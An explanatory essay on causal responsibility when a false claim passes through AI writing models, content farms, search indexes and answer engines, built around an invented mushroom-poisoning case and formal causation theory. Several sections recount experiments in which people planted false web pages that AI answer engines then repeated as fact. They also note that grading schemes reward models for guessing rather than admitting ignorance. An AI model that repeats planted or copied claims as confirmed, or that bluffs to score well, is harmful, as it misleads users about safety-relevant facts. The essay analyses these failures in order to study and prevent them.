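# Who or what is responsible when a failure passes through a chain of separate AI systems

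## How does a false statement pass from one AI system to another?

People increasingly get their information from software that reads the output of other software. For example, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes an article with a mistake in it. A website publishes the article, other websites run it through rewriting tools, a search company stores the pages, and another company's chatbot reads them and gives a user one answer. If the user acts on the answer and comes to harm, several systems and companies contributed to it, and it is unclear which of them is responsible. Each is a link in a chain, where a link is any system, company or person whose output or act the next one depends on.

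Harm with many contributors is an old problem. Philosophers have theories of causation, engineers have methods for investigating accidents, and courts have rules for deciding who pays when several parties contributed to one loss. Most of these tools were developed for people and machines whose part in events somebody could inspect afterwards. In a chain of AI systems, the systems may belong to companies that have never heard of each other, and often no person looks at what passes between them. Any answer about responsibility therefore depends on what each system does to a statement.

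### An invented case

Company A, the developer, built a writing model. Content farm B, the deployer, uses it for a website that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money. B asks the model for an article on wild food. The article falsely claims that a certain poisonous mushroom is edible and that a named botanist who had warned against eating it was convicted of fraud. B publishes the article without reading it. Four other sites copy it with rewriting tools, so both claims now appear on five pages in five wordings.

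Company C runs a crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores their text in a searchable index. The crawler indexes all five pages. Company D runs an answer engine, a service that retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them. The engine has a fixed rule of stating whatever at least two of the retrieved pages agree on. A reader asks about the mushroom, and the engine repeats both claims. The reader eats the mushroom and loses 100,000 euros in medical costs and earnings, and the botanist loses work.

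D's rule is a simplification, since the operators of real answer engines do not publish how they weigh pages. A fixed threshold makes it possible to say exactly what the engine would have answered if one page, or four, had been missing. The two claims also reinforce each other, because someone who saw the botanist's warning might have put the mushroom down, but the story about the fraud conviction gives that person a reason to ignore it.

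In this case, B may subscribe to A's model and D may pay to search C's index, but no company has promised another that the text is true, and the botanist has no dealings with any of them. In other chains, contracts tie the systems together. A hospital might buy transcription from one supplier and summaries of patient files from another, and if a wrong dose gets into a file, the contracts can settle who had to check it and who bears the loss. One company may also run several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own) as a team, with one searching, another drafting and another checking. A false statement can travel through such a team much as it travels across the web, but the company chose all the agents and can read all their logs. Questions of responsibility are hardest in chains like the botanist's, which have neither such contracts nor a common operator.

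### Why a language model invents facts

In pretraining, the first of a model's two learning stages, a training program adjusts the model until its output resembles a huge collection of existing text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage alone leads to false statements, even if the collection contains none.

Their argument goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false, and try to sort them. Any language model can serve as a sorter: if it gives a statement a high enough probability, count the statement as true. A model that wrote only true statements, and otherwise matched its training text well, would therefore also sort well. Turn this around, and wherever sorting is hopeless, writing must go wrong too. In symbols,

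err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of sorting mistakes, |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements in play, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Spelling has patterns, so models can sort correct spellings from wrong ones and rarely misspell. Birthdays have no such patterns, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after pretraining, so the minimum error rate is high. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

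The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade their models often prevents this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that abstains when unsure.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that the rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make things up about it. A little-known botanist is such a subject. If the training text doesn't include whether the botanist has a criminal record, the model has little to infer it from, just as it would for a birthday.

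Models have become better at this, though unevenly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across professional fields, the best model answers 79% of questions correctly. Another leading model has the lowest rate of bluffing. Of the questions it fails to answer correctly, it gets only 4% plainly wrong, and it gives a partial answer or none to the rest. So a model that rarely invents answers is possible, but a content farm that makes its money from volume has little reason to pay for one or to notice the difference.

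### From one page to five

The two claims appeared in a chat window as the output of a program, perhaps under a notice that the program makes mistakes. Publishing them on B's site leaves their wording unchanged but adds a headline, a date and possibly an author's name, so they look like any other article on the web.

When a language model rewrites a text, it tends to keep a false claim even as it changes the wording. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated small communities of language models that wrote articles over five rounds from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts. In one version, the models' own articles became source material for the next round. In the other, outside texts with the same word limit took their place. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the models' articles were reused and in 85 of 96 when they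 were not. However, fewer articles openly endorsed the claim when the models' articles were reused (14, compared with 22).

For example, one of the false claims placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. An article then reported that most community posts placed the event in Houston, which passed the false location to the next writer without asserting that it was correct. Liu also tried removing the false detail from the returned articles, but this made little difference overall because the other material given to the models still contained it.

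The effect is modest and varies by model and by fact. Liu also supplied the models with three false accounts for every correct one, so the figures do not apply to the open web, but the distinction between containing a claim and endorsing it does seem to. If one of the four copying sites had softened the mushroom claim to "some sources describe it as edible", an engine that counts agreeing pages could easily have counted that page too.

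### From five pages to one answer

A false page can do no harm through an answer engine unless a search system has found it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made up 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects about which the web held little or nothing reliable (data voids) and published one page for each. They then put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and the answer used, cited or listed the planted page in 31% of the tests. The figure was 42.3% for pages that sat on an established site or that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand. Together, the two figures imply that answers almost never used, cited or listed the other fifteen pages, which the researchers simply put online for crawlers to discover. Everything that follows in the invented case therefore depends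 on Company C's part, even though it looks like mere storage.

A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, as *SourceBench* (2026) explains, so answer engines search the web for current pages that the model can use in addition to its own recall. In this procedure, called retrieval, the engine turns the user's question into one or more search queries, receives a list of pages, selects some of them, and places their text in the model's input together with the question. It may repeat the search several times before the model writes an answer from that material.

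Google uses a custom version of its Gemini model, together with its ordinary ranking system, to write AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A reader who scrolls down to check an answer will often not find the pages it came from.

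Users lose the most information when a system merges its sources into one answer. A list of links shows where each claim comes from, so a reader can see, for example, that the only sources are two blogs and a forum. A paragraph of prose presents every claim in the company's own voice. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain has pointed out that this may also expose the company to legal claims that a list of links would not. Guerra and colleagues found a warning attached to only 26.8% of the planted content that the models used or cited.

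Merging can also make repetition look like confirmation. Agreement among five people is good evidence if each looked into the matter, but if they all read the same letter, it is worth about as much as the letter alone. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 100 chance of being true before any pages are considered, and a page making the claim is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Five pages with independent sources each multiply the odds by four, raising the chance to about 91%. If four of the five are copies, only the original counts, because the copies would exist whether or not the claim was true. The chance then rises to only about 4%.

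An engine that treats the five pages as independent is therefore wrong by a very wide margin. The text may not reveal the copying, because the rewriting tools have changed the wording and copying sites seldom name their sources. D's rule of two agreeing pages would be a sensible precaution if the pages were independent, but it gives no protection against copies.

### Recorded cases

*The AI Slop Loop*, by Lily Ray, who runs a search-engine consultancy, describes the closest real parallel. In 2025 Ray asked the answer engine Perplexity for news in her field and read about a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a change to how Google ranks websites. No such update had taken place. Google had not named its core updates for years, and Ray would have expected many messages about a real one. Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged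 to be machine-written. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's own AI products were still describing the update and its effects.

Ray proposes a loop in which one machine-written article contains an invented detail, automated sites scrape and rewrite it, and the detail soon has enough citations for an answer engine to treat it as fact. She rightly calls this a working theory, because she did not identify the first page or the model that wrote it, and she judged the posts to be machine-written from reading them. The story most likely began as an AI error, but a person may have started it.

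In January 2026 Ray tested the last part of the loop. She published an article on her own site about another Google update that had never happened, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews presented the update as real, with her site as the only source. When asked about the pizza, AI Overviews connected it to a real episode, Google's trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray took the article down after hearing that feeds and scrapers were already passing it on.

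Germain tried the same thing on a personal site with few visitors, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat them, according to the BBC article that Ray quotes.

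Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that put her in first place, but the AI answer still named Germain. He guesses that this was because several other pages by then mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make an AI system more likely to repeat the claim it corrects. We would expect this if the system is better at detecting that a page mentions a claim than at detecting whether the writer agrees with it.

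Only the "Perspectives" update appears to have begun with an AI error. In the pizza story, the hot-dog contest and the 56 pages of Guerra and colleagues, a person chose the falsehood, even where a model wrote the text. These planted cases are good evidence about the later links in the chain, because an answer engine has no access to the intentions behind a page, and they show that one page can be enough. They do not show how often models' own inventions reach the web and spread. The tests also favored the falsehood, since the testers picked subjects that no other page covered and asked questions that contained the planted terms. Someone asking about a known poisonous mushroom would probably find some correct pages as well.

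Intention matters for the remedies too. By May 2026, Google had named the manipulation of AI answers in its spam policy (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). That wording fits Germain's page better than content farm B's, because B's owner wants to sell advertising and isn't trying to deceive an answer engine about mushrooms.

### How often answers depart from their sources

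AI-written pages already make up a fair part of what answer engines read. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed about three in ten articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. These are not error rates, since AI-written text can be accurate.

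Xu and colleagues measured what the search engine adds at the last step. They ran 55,393 popular searches between March and April 2026 and split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of these. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers could not read videos and social media posts. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Health answers did better than most, with about 95% of claims supported.

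Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported much worse results from the AI company Oumi, which tested Google's AI Overviews on difficult factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the Overviews answered correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and a third of all individual claims lacked support. Google replied that the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

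Much of the gap between 11% and a third probably comes from differences in method. Oumi's questions were harder than everyday searches. Its checker also compared each claim with only the short passages that Google had marked as the source, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. The 11% figure seems the better guide to what ordinary users see.

Oumi also compared an older and a newer Gemini model on the same 158 questions. The share of all answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% with the older model to 56% with the newer one. Ray and The Decoder both misreport these figures as shares of the correct answers only, an example of how people can also change a statement when they retell it.

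The difficulty with these measurements in the mushroom case is that a claim can be supported by its sources and still be false. D's engine found five pages that called the mushroom edible and reported them accurately, so both of its claims would count as fully supported by the test that Xu and colleagues used. Oumi checked answers against the truth, but only on the point the user had asked about. If a user had asked whether the mushroom was edible, such a test would have caught the first error but passed the sentence about the botanist's conviction, which nobody had asked for.

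## What does it mean to say that one link caused the harm?

Anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for the 100,000 euros needs a claim about what caused one particular event, such as "Company A's model caused this reader's poisoning." A general claim, such as "Machine-written errors cause poisonings," is not enough. Philosophers call the causation of a particular event actual causation, and it is surprisingly hard to define when a claim about it is true.

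### The but-for test

Most attempts begin with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. To apply it, we imagine the world with one thing changed, let later events follow from that change, and see whether the harm still occurs.

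A, B, C and D are all but-for causes of the harm to the reader. If Company A's model had not invented the claim about the mushroom, content farm B would have published a harmless article, the four other sites would have copied it, and the reader would be well, assuming that B would not have used another model with the same flaw. If B had not published the article, the other sites would have had nothing to copy. If Company C had not indexed the five pages, D's engine would have had nothing to retrieve, provided that D searches no other index. If the engine had not repeated the claim, the reader would have left the mushroom alone.

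No single copying site made the difference between harm and no harm. If you removed any one of them, four pages would still make the claim, twice as many as D's rule requires, so the reader would get the same answer and eat the same mushroom. Each site's owner can therefore truthfully say that the harm would have happened without them. But the four sites together did make the difference, because if none of them had copied the claim, the engine would have found only one page and would not have given that answer.

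The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The reader's decision to eat the mushroom passes it, and so does the reader's birth. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, discusses a favorite example of the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which an assassin would not have shot the president if the assassin's great-grandmother had never had a child. Lawyers narrow the list by requiring legal cause in addition to factual causation. That added requirement can't bring back the copying sites, which the but-for test has already excluded.

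### Too many contributors, or one that came too late

A harm is overdetermined when it has more contributors than were needed to cause it. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither caused it.

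Pre-emption looks similar but needs a different answer. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the but-for test. But we still want to call Suzy's throw a cause and not Billy's, because his rock never touched the bottle.

D's engine could produce either pattern. In the case as described, it reads all five pages and counts them, which is overdetermination. If it instead read the pages in order and stopped as soon as two agreed, it would open only B's page and the first copy. The first copy would then be like Suzy's rock, and the three unread copies would be like Billy's. Both engines give the reader the same answer, and only a record of which pages were opened could distinguish the two. Halpern illustrates the general point with a shooting. To show that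 one gunman and not another killed the victim, we need some fact that would have been different if the other had done it, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

Philosophers have worked on such cases for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that this work has cast doubt on every simple analysis of causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened. Of the more complicated analyses, two have had the most influence on law and computer science.

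### A necessary part of something sufficient

Lawyers address this problem with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and Wright developed it into a general test. Under this test, something was a cause if it belonged to a group of things that actually happened and were together enough to bring about the harm, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. It still counts as a cause even if some other group would also have been enough.

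For the first copying site, such a group contains B's page, this one copy, C's index, D's rule, and the reader's question and trust in the answer. Together, these are enough for the poisoning. Without the copy, the group would have only one page, and the engine would not state the claim. So the first copying site was a cause, and by the same reasoning so were the other three.

In the engine that stops early, the unread copies are not causes. Any sufficient group that depended on one of them would have to include the engine opening it, which never happened. Wright treats the legal textbooks' example of two fires in the same way. If the second fire arrives after the first has burned the house down, it is not a cause of the damage, because one of the conditions it needed, a house still standing, is missing.

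*Warren v. Parkhurst*, decided in New York in 1904, has almost the same structure as the case of the copying sites. Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was trivial, but the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. "No one defendant caused that injury," the court wrote. "All of the defendants did cause it." Wright shows how the NESS test resolves the apparent paradox. If some number N of discharges was enough to ruin the land, each mill was a necessary member of a group made up of itself and N − 1 others. For the pages in D's engine, N is two. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, reports that the highest courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use the test.

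Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Drinking poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, so Claire's poisoning would count as a cause. Wright answers that the group of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the first two conditions already guarantee her death, whether from the poison or something else, and asks why the group needs a third. If it does, he asks whether it should also include that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

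The objection is fair against the test as lawyers usually state it, but it can be answered. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that Wright's causal laws are the same sort of thing as the equations computer scientists use, since both give the result that follows from certain conditions, and both run in one direction only. A set of conditions is then sufficient for a result if the equation yields that result whatever values the remaining variables take. Wright is skeptical of formal accounts of this kind, but as Beckers points out, he objects to the counterfactual definitions people have built from the equations, and one can use the equations without accepting those definitions.

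### Writing the chain as equations

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a model of the situation and define causes within it. A model of the mushroom case needs a variable for each thing that might have gone differently. Each takes the value 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

- A: the writing model produces the false claim
- B: the content farm publishes it
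- S1, S2, S3, S4: the four copying sites publish it
- C: the index contains the pages
- D: the answer engine repeats the claim
- H: the reader comes to harm

The equations state how each value depends on earlier ones:

B = A

S1 = B, S2 = B, S3 = B, S4 = B

D = 1 if C = 1 and B + S1 + S2 + S3 + S4 ≥ 2, and otherwise D = 0

H = D

Circumstances outside the model set A and C to 1. The equations work only from right to left. Changing B to 0 removes all four copies, but changing S1 to 0 leaves B's article in place. To find out what would have happened, we replace one equation with a fixed value and recalculate the rest.

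A contingency is an imagined setting of some of the other variables. In the version that Halpern sets out, X is a cause of the harm under these conditions:

1. X and the harm both happened.
2. There is a contingency under which (a) the harm disappears if X changes, and (b) the harm occurs if X stays as it was. Part (b) must hold even if we apply only some of the contingency, and even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
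3. X contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would be a cause of the forest fire.

The first copying site's action, S1, is a cause of the harm. In the contingency where the other three sites copied nothing (S2 = S3 = S4 = 0), two pages remain. If S1 also becomes 0, only one page is left, the engine does not repeat the claim, and nobody is harmed. If S1 stays at 1, the harm occurs, and it still occurs if any of the missing copies are restored, because they only add to the count.

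Condition 2(b) limits the contingencies we can use. Without it, we could imagine that Suzy never threw, find that the bottle now depended on Billy, and conclude that his throw was a cause. But if we set the variable "Billy's rock hits the bottle" back to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so his throw fails the condition. An unread copy fails in the same way if the model has a variable for whether the engine opened it.

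Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later proposed a simpler and stricter rule, under which we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The four copying sites are then a cause together, and each is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. This is very close to what the New York court wrote about the mills. The choice between the two versions seems to matter little here, since both connect every copying site to the harm.

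### How close a contributor came to being decisive

Whichever definition we choose, a site that made one of four redundant copies ends up under the same heading as the model that invented the claim. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate such contributors by degree. A contributor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the harm would depend on this contributor alone. Something that is not a cause scores 0.

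Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote decides the result. For one of them to become decisive, five other people would have to change their votes, making the count 6–5. Then k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the count was 6–5 to begin with, each of the six winning votes was already decisive, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/501.

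A copying site becomes decisive once the other three copies are removed. That takes three changes, so k = 3 and its score is 1/4. A, B, C and D are already decisive, so each scores 1.

The scores add up to 4 + 4 × 1/4 = 5, or 6 if we include the reader's decision to eat the mushroom. The winning voters' scores in the elections don't add up to 1 either, since they total 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close race. The scores are therefore not shares of a whole, and dividing the 100,000 euros takes a separate rule.

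The measure also lowers each copying site's score as more sites copy, although none of them has behaved any better. If only one site had copied the article, its page and B's would have made exactly two, and that site would have scored 1. With twenty copying sites, each scores 1/20. This is reasonable if we want to know how much good it would have done to take down one particular page, but it would be perverse as a measure of wrongdoing.

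Halpern concedes that the definition is naive and mentions alternatives, such as halving the score with each change needed, which would give a copying site 1/8, or giving some contributors more weight than others. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, writes that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later experiments that suggest people also consider how many different ways a contributor could have become decisive.

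### Five farms instead of one

So far the five pages have all come from B's article. Now suppose nobody copies anything. Five content farms independently ask Company A's model for an article on wild food, and the model gives all five the same false claim. D's engine finds five pages, as before.

Company A still scores 1, because without the model's error none of the five pages would make the claim. But B is now one farm among five. If it had published nothing, four pages would have remained, and three other farms would have to drop out before B's article became decisive. B's score falls from 1 to 1/4 because the other pages no longer depend on its article, even though B published that article without reading it, as it did in the original case.

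An investigator who follows one page at a time and treats the other four as given could easily miss Company A's role. The first farm's page came from A's model, but a correct article from the model would have made no difference on that path, because the other four pages would still have been online. The same holds for each of the other pages. Halpern uses a smaller example with the same structure, one source and two paths, to argue against a definition of causation that examines single paths. The source in that example is a but-for cause of the outcome, yet it makes no difference along either path when we hold the other fixed. To see what a common source contributed, we have to change it on all its paths at once.

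In another variant, each of the five farms uses a different developer's model, and all five models make the same error. Now no developer is decisive, because each model scores 1/4. Each farm also scores 1/4, and only the index and the answer engine score 1.

| Contributor | One farm, four copies | Five farms, one model | Five farms, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each writing model | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
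| Each content farm | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Each copying site | 1/4 | none | none |
| C's index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D's answer engine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all scores | 5 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

Five unconnected models, though, would be unlikely to make the same mistake about the same mushroom. If they did, we should suspect a common cause, such as a web page that all five developers had used as training text. If we add that page to the causal model as a variable on which all five errors depend, whoever wrote it scores 1. So whether anyone at the start of the chain is decisive depends on how far back investigators look, and on whether the developers' records allow them to look that far.

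### Who chooses the variables?

Some readers will be uneasy that the last step produced a new decisive cause by adding a variable that the definition did not require. Halpern and Pearl openly accept that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular model.

Whether an event counts as a cause depends on which values the model's variables can take as much as on which variables it includes. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, one company discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to do the damage. If the larger polluter could only have discharged all 15 units or nothing, the smaller discharge was not a cause, because it would have made no difference in either case. If the larger polluter could have discharged 4 units, the smaller discharge was a cause, because it would have been decisive in that case.

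Even the exact wording of the definition can change a score. Suppose B had never published its article but one copy was somehow online anyway. The other copies would disappear, except the one on the site we are examining, which we hold in place. That leaves two pages, so a single change would have made the site decisive. Halpern's version excludes this contingency because it requires a contingency to work even when only part of it applies. If we only remove B's article, the propped-up copy disappears too and one page is left. The earlier version that Chockler and Halpern used lacks this requirement, so the site scores 1/2 under it instead of 1/4, unless we rule out a copy without an original as unreasonable.

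Halpern replies that dependence on a model is an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer will model the bend and a politician will model the drinking age, and each may learn something useful. If two people disagree about the cause, they can argue about whose model describes the world better, as people already do in court.

I find this convincing where the facts can settle such an argument. An expert can check whether a valve had intermediate settings. But for a real answer engine, the result depends mostly on an unpublished rule for weighing pages. Without D's invented threshold, we could not arrive at 1/4 or any other number for a copying site.

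### What counts as normal

Equations alone cannot always identify what caused an outcome. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives. The absence of poison and the antidote are each enough for survival, just as lightning and a match are each enough for a fire, so the same equations describe both cases. But most people would say that the match was a cause of the fire and the antidote was not a cause of the survival.

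Halpern's solution, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, ranks imagined worlds by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if it leads to a world at least as normal as the actual one. This also explains why we rarely call oxygen the cause of a fire, because a world without oxygen is far less normal than ours.

In the mushroom case, the ranking may make C a background condition rather than a cause. A search index ordinarily stores whatever pages its crawler finds, so a world in which it skips five unremarkable pages is arguably less normal than the actual one. The copying sites are harder to classify because "normal" can mean either frequent or in keeping with moral rules and accepted conventions. If such sites routinely scrape and rewrite other people's articles, then a world in which all four refrain is less normal, and none of them is a cause. But if copying unchecked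 text about poisonous mushrooms breaks a rule that publishers ought to follow, that world is more normal, and all four are causes.

Halpern admits that this could let people get any answer they like, since a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. But he argues that psychology and law restrict which rankings we can choose. For example, if a seat belt falls below the legal standard and breaks, we can call it a cause of the death, but if it meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, we blame the circumstances of the crash. This reply works for seat belts because a standard exists. When there is no agreed standard for what an answer engine must check before it tells people what is safe to eat, calling its behavior normal or abnormal takes a side in the dispute.

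### Failures to check

Many of the things we might blame the companies for are omissions. B did not read the article, and D did not find out whether its five pages were independent. If either company had checked and acted on what it found, the reader would not have been harmed, so both failures pass the but-for test. But the failure of every mushroom expert who might have noticed the page and written to B passes it too.

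Halpern discusses this problem using a hospital of 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to a patient forgets the treatment and the patient stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have given it, so if the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions count as causes. Leaving the 99 out of the model only hides the decision to treat them differently. The ranking by normality gives a reason for that decision, because doctors typically treat their own patients and not anyone else's, so only the assigned doctor's omission departs from what we expect. By the same reasoning, B's failure to read its own article is a better candidate for a cause than the silence of a stranger who knows about mushrooms. Whether D's failure to look for copies is like the assigned doctor's omission depends on what we expect of an answer engine.

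Omissions can also overdetermine a harm. Suppose B could have attached a machine-readable label, "not reviewed by a person", that survived copying, and D could have built its engine to skip pages with that label, but neither did. B can correctly say that a label would have changed nothing, because D's engine would have ignored it, and D can correctly say that skipping labelled pages would have changed nothing, because there were none. By the but-for test, neither omission caused the harm.

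On Halpern and Pearl's definition, both omissions caused the harm. The harm would have depended on B's omission if D's engine had obeyed labels, and on D's omission if B had acted. One change is enough to make either omission decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, courts mostly impose no liability for overdetermined omissions, even when everyone involved had a duty to act. That seems a poor result for chains of AI systems, where a safeguard at one link often works only if another link supports it, and each company can cite the other's neglect to justify its own.

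### Being a cause and being to blame

A, B, C and D all have a degree of responsibility of 1, but few people would think equally badly of all four. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting. To calculate it, we multiply the degree of responsibility in each situation the person considered possible by the probability they gave that situation, then add up the results.

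In one illustration, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that, before copying the article, the owner of a copying site thinks there is a 90% chance the article will do no harm, a 6% chance it will do harm with this site as the only copier, and a 4% chance it will do harm with three other copiers. The site's degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1 and 1/4. The owner's degree of blame is therefore 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.07, well below the site's actual degree of responsibility of 1/4.

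But the owner's optimism may be careless. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the second standard. Suppose the site's owner should have known how often cheap machine-written articles contain invented facts, and should have put the three chances at 50%, 30% and 20%. The degree of blame then rises to 0.35, which is more than 1/4.

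This separates the four companies, which causation could not do. B had the article and chose not to read it, so its ignorance is a weak excuse. D could have known that websites copy one another and that agreement between copies proves very little. A knew that its model sometimes invents facts but could not have known about this article. C probably had the least reason to expect harm from storing five more web pages.

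The definition still leaves out much of what people mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that it ignores intentions and alternative courses of action, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that it also ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. If B's owner had planted the false claim about the mushroom to hurt people, B's degree of responsibility would still be 1. Its degree of blame would be higher only if the owner had been more certain that the claim would do harm.

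## How do accident investigators explain a failure with many contributors?

An accident investigator would ask how the poisoning became possible and what would prevent another before asking who was to blame. Safety researchers have built several models to answer these questions, based mostly on accidents in factories, power plants and aircraft. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* traces them from Heinrich's in 1931 to Hollnagel's in 2012. The models differ in what they count as a cause, so two competent investigators using different models could study the same five pages and list different causes.

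### Dominoes and slices of cheese

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, compared an accident to five falling dominoes: a person's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each knocks over the next, so removing the third prevents the accident and the injury. Heinrich attributed nearly nine in ten industrial accidents to people's unsafe acts. In the mushroom case, an investigator looking for such an act would probably choose B's decision to publish an article nobody had read, or the reader's decision to eat the mushroom.

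A row of dominoes describes the step from A's model to B's page well enough, but it has no branches, so it can't account for the four copying sites. The but-for test fails to account for them for the same reason.

The psychologist James Reason paid more attention to safeguards. In his Swiss cheese model, an organization puts several layers of defense between a hazard and the people it could harm. Every layer has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes by people close to the accident. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing, which managers may have created years before. The mushroom case has five possible layers: A's training of its model to admit ignorance, B's editing, C's spam filters, D's two-page rule and the reader's own caution. B published more than anyone there could read, which is a latent condition.

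Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If four layers each independently stop 90% of false claims, one false claim in 10,000 gets through. But if every false claim that gets past the first layer also gets past the other three, one in ten gets through. A fluent, plausible article is likely to pass several layers for the same reason, and copying makes D's rule support a false claim instead of stopping it.

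### Complexity and cost-cutting

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have accidents however careful people are. He called these "normal accidents" and attributed them to the system's structure. As Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) summarize his argument in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the parts of such systems interact in complex ways, so small failures combine unexpectedly, and they are tightly coupled, so one step follows another before anyone can step in. Popchanovska and colleagues see both features in organizations that use AI, where a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse.

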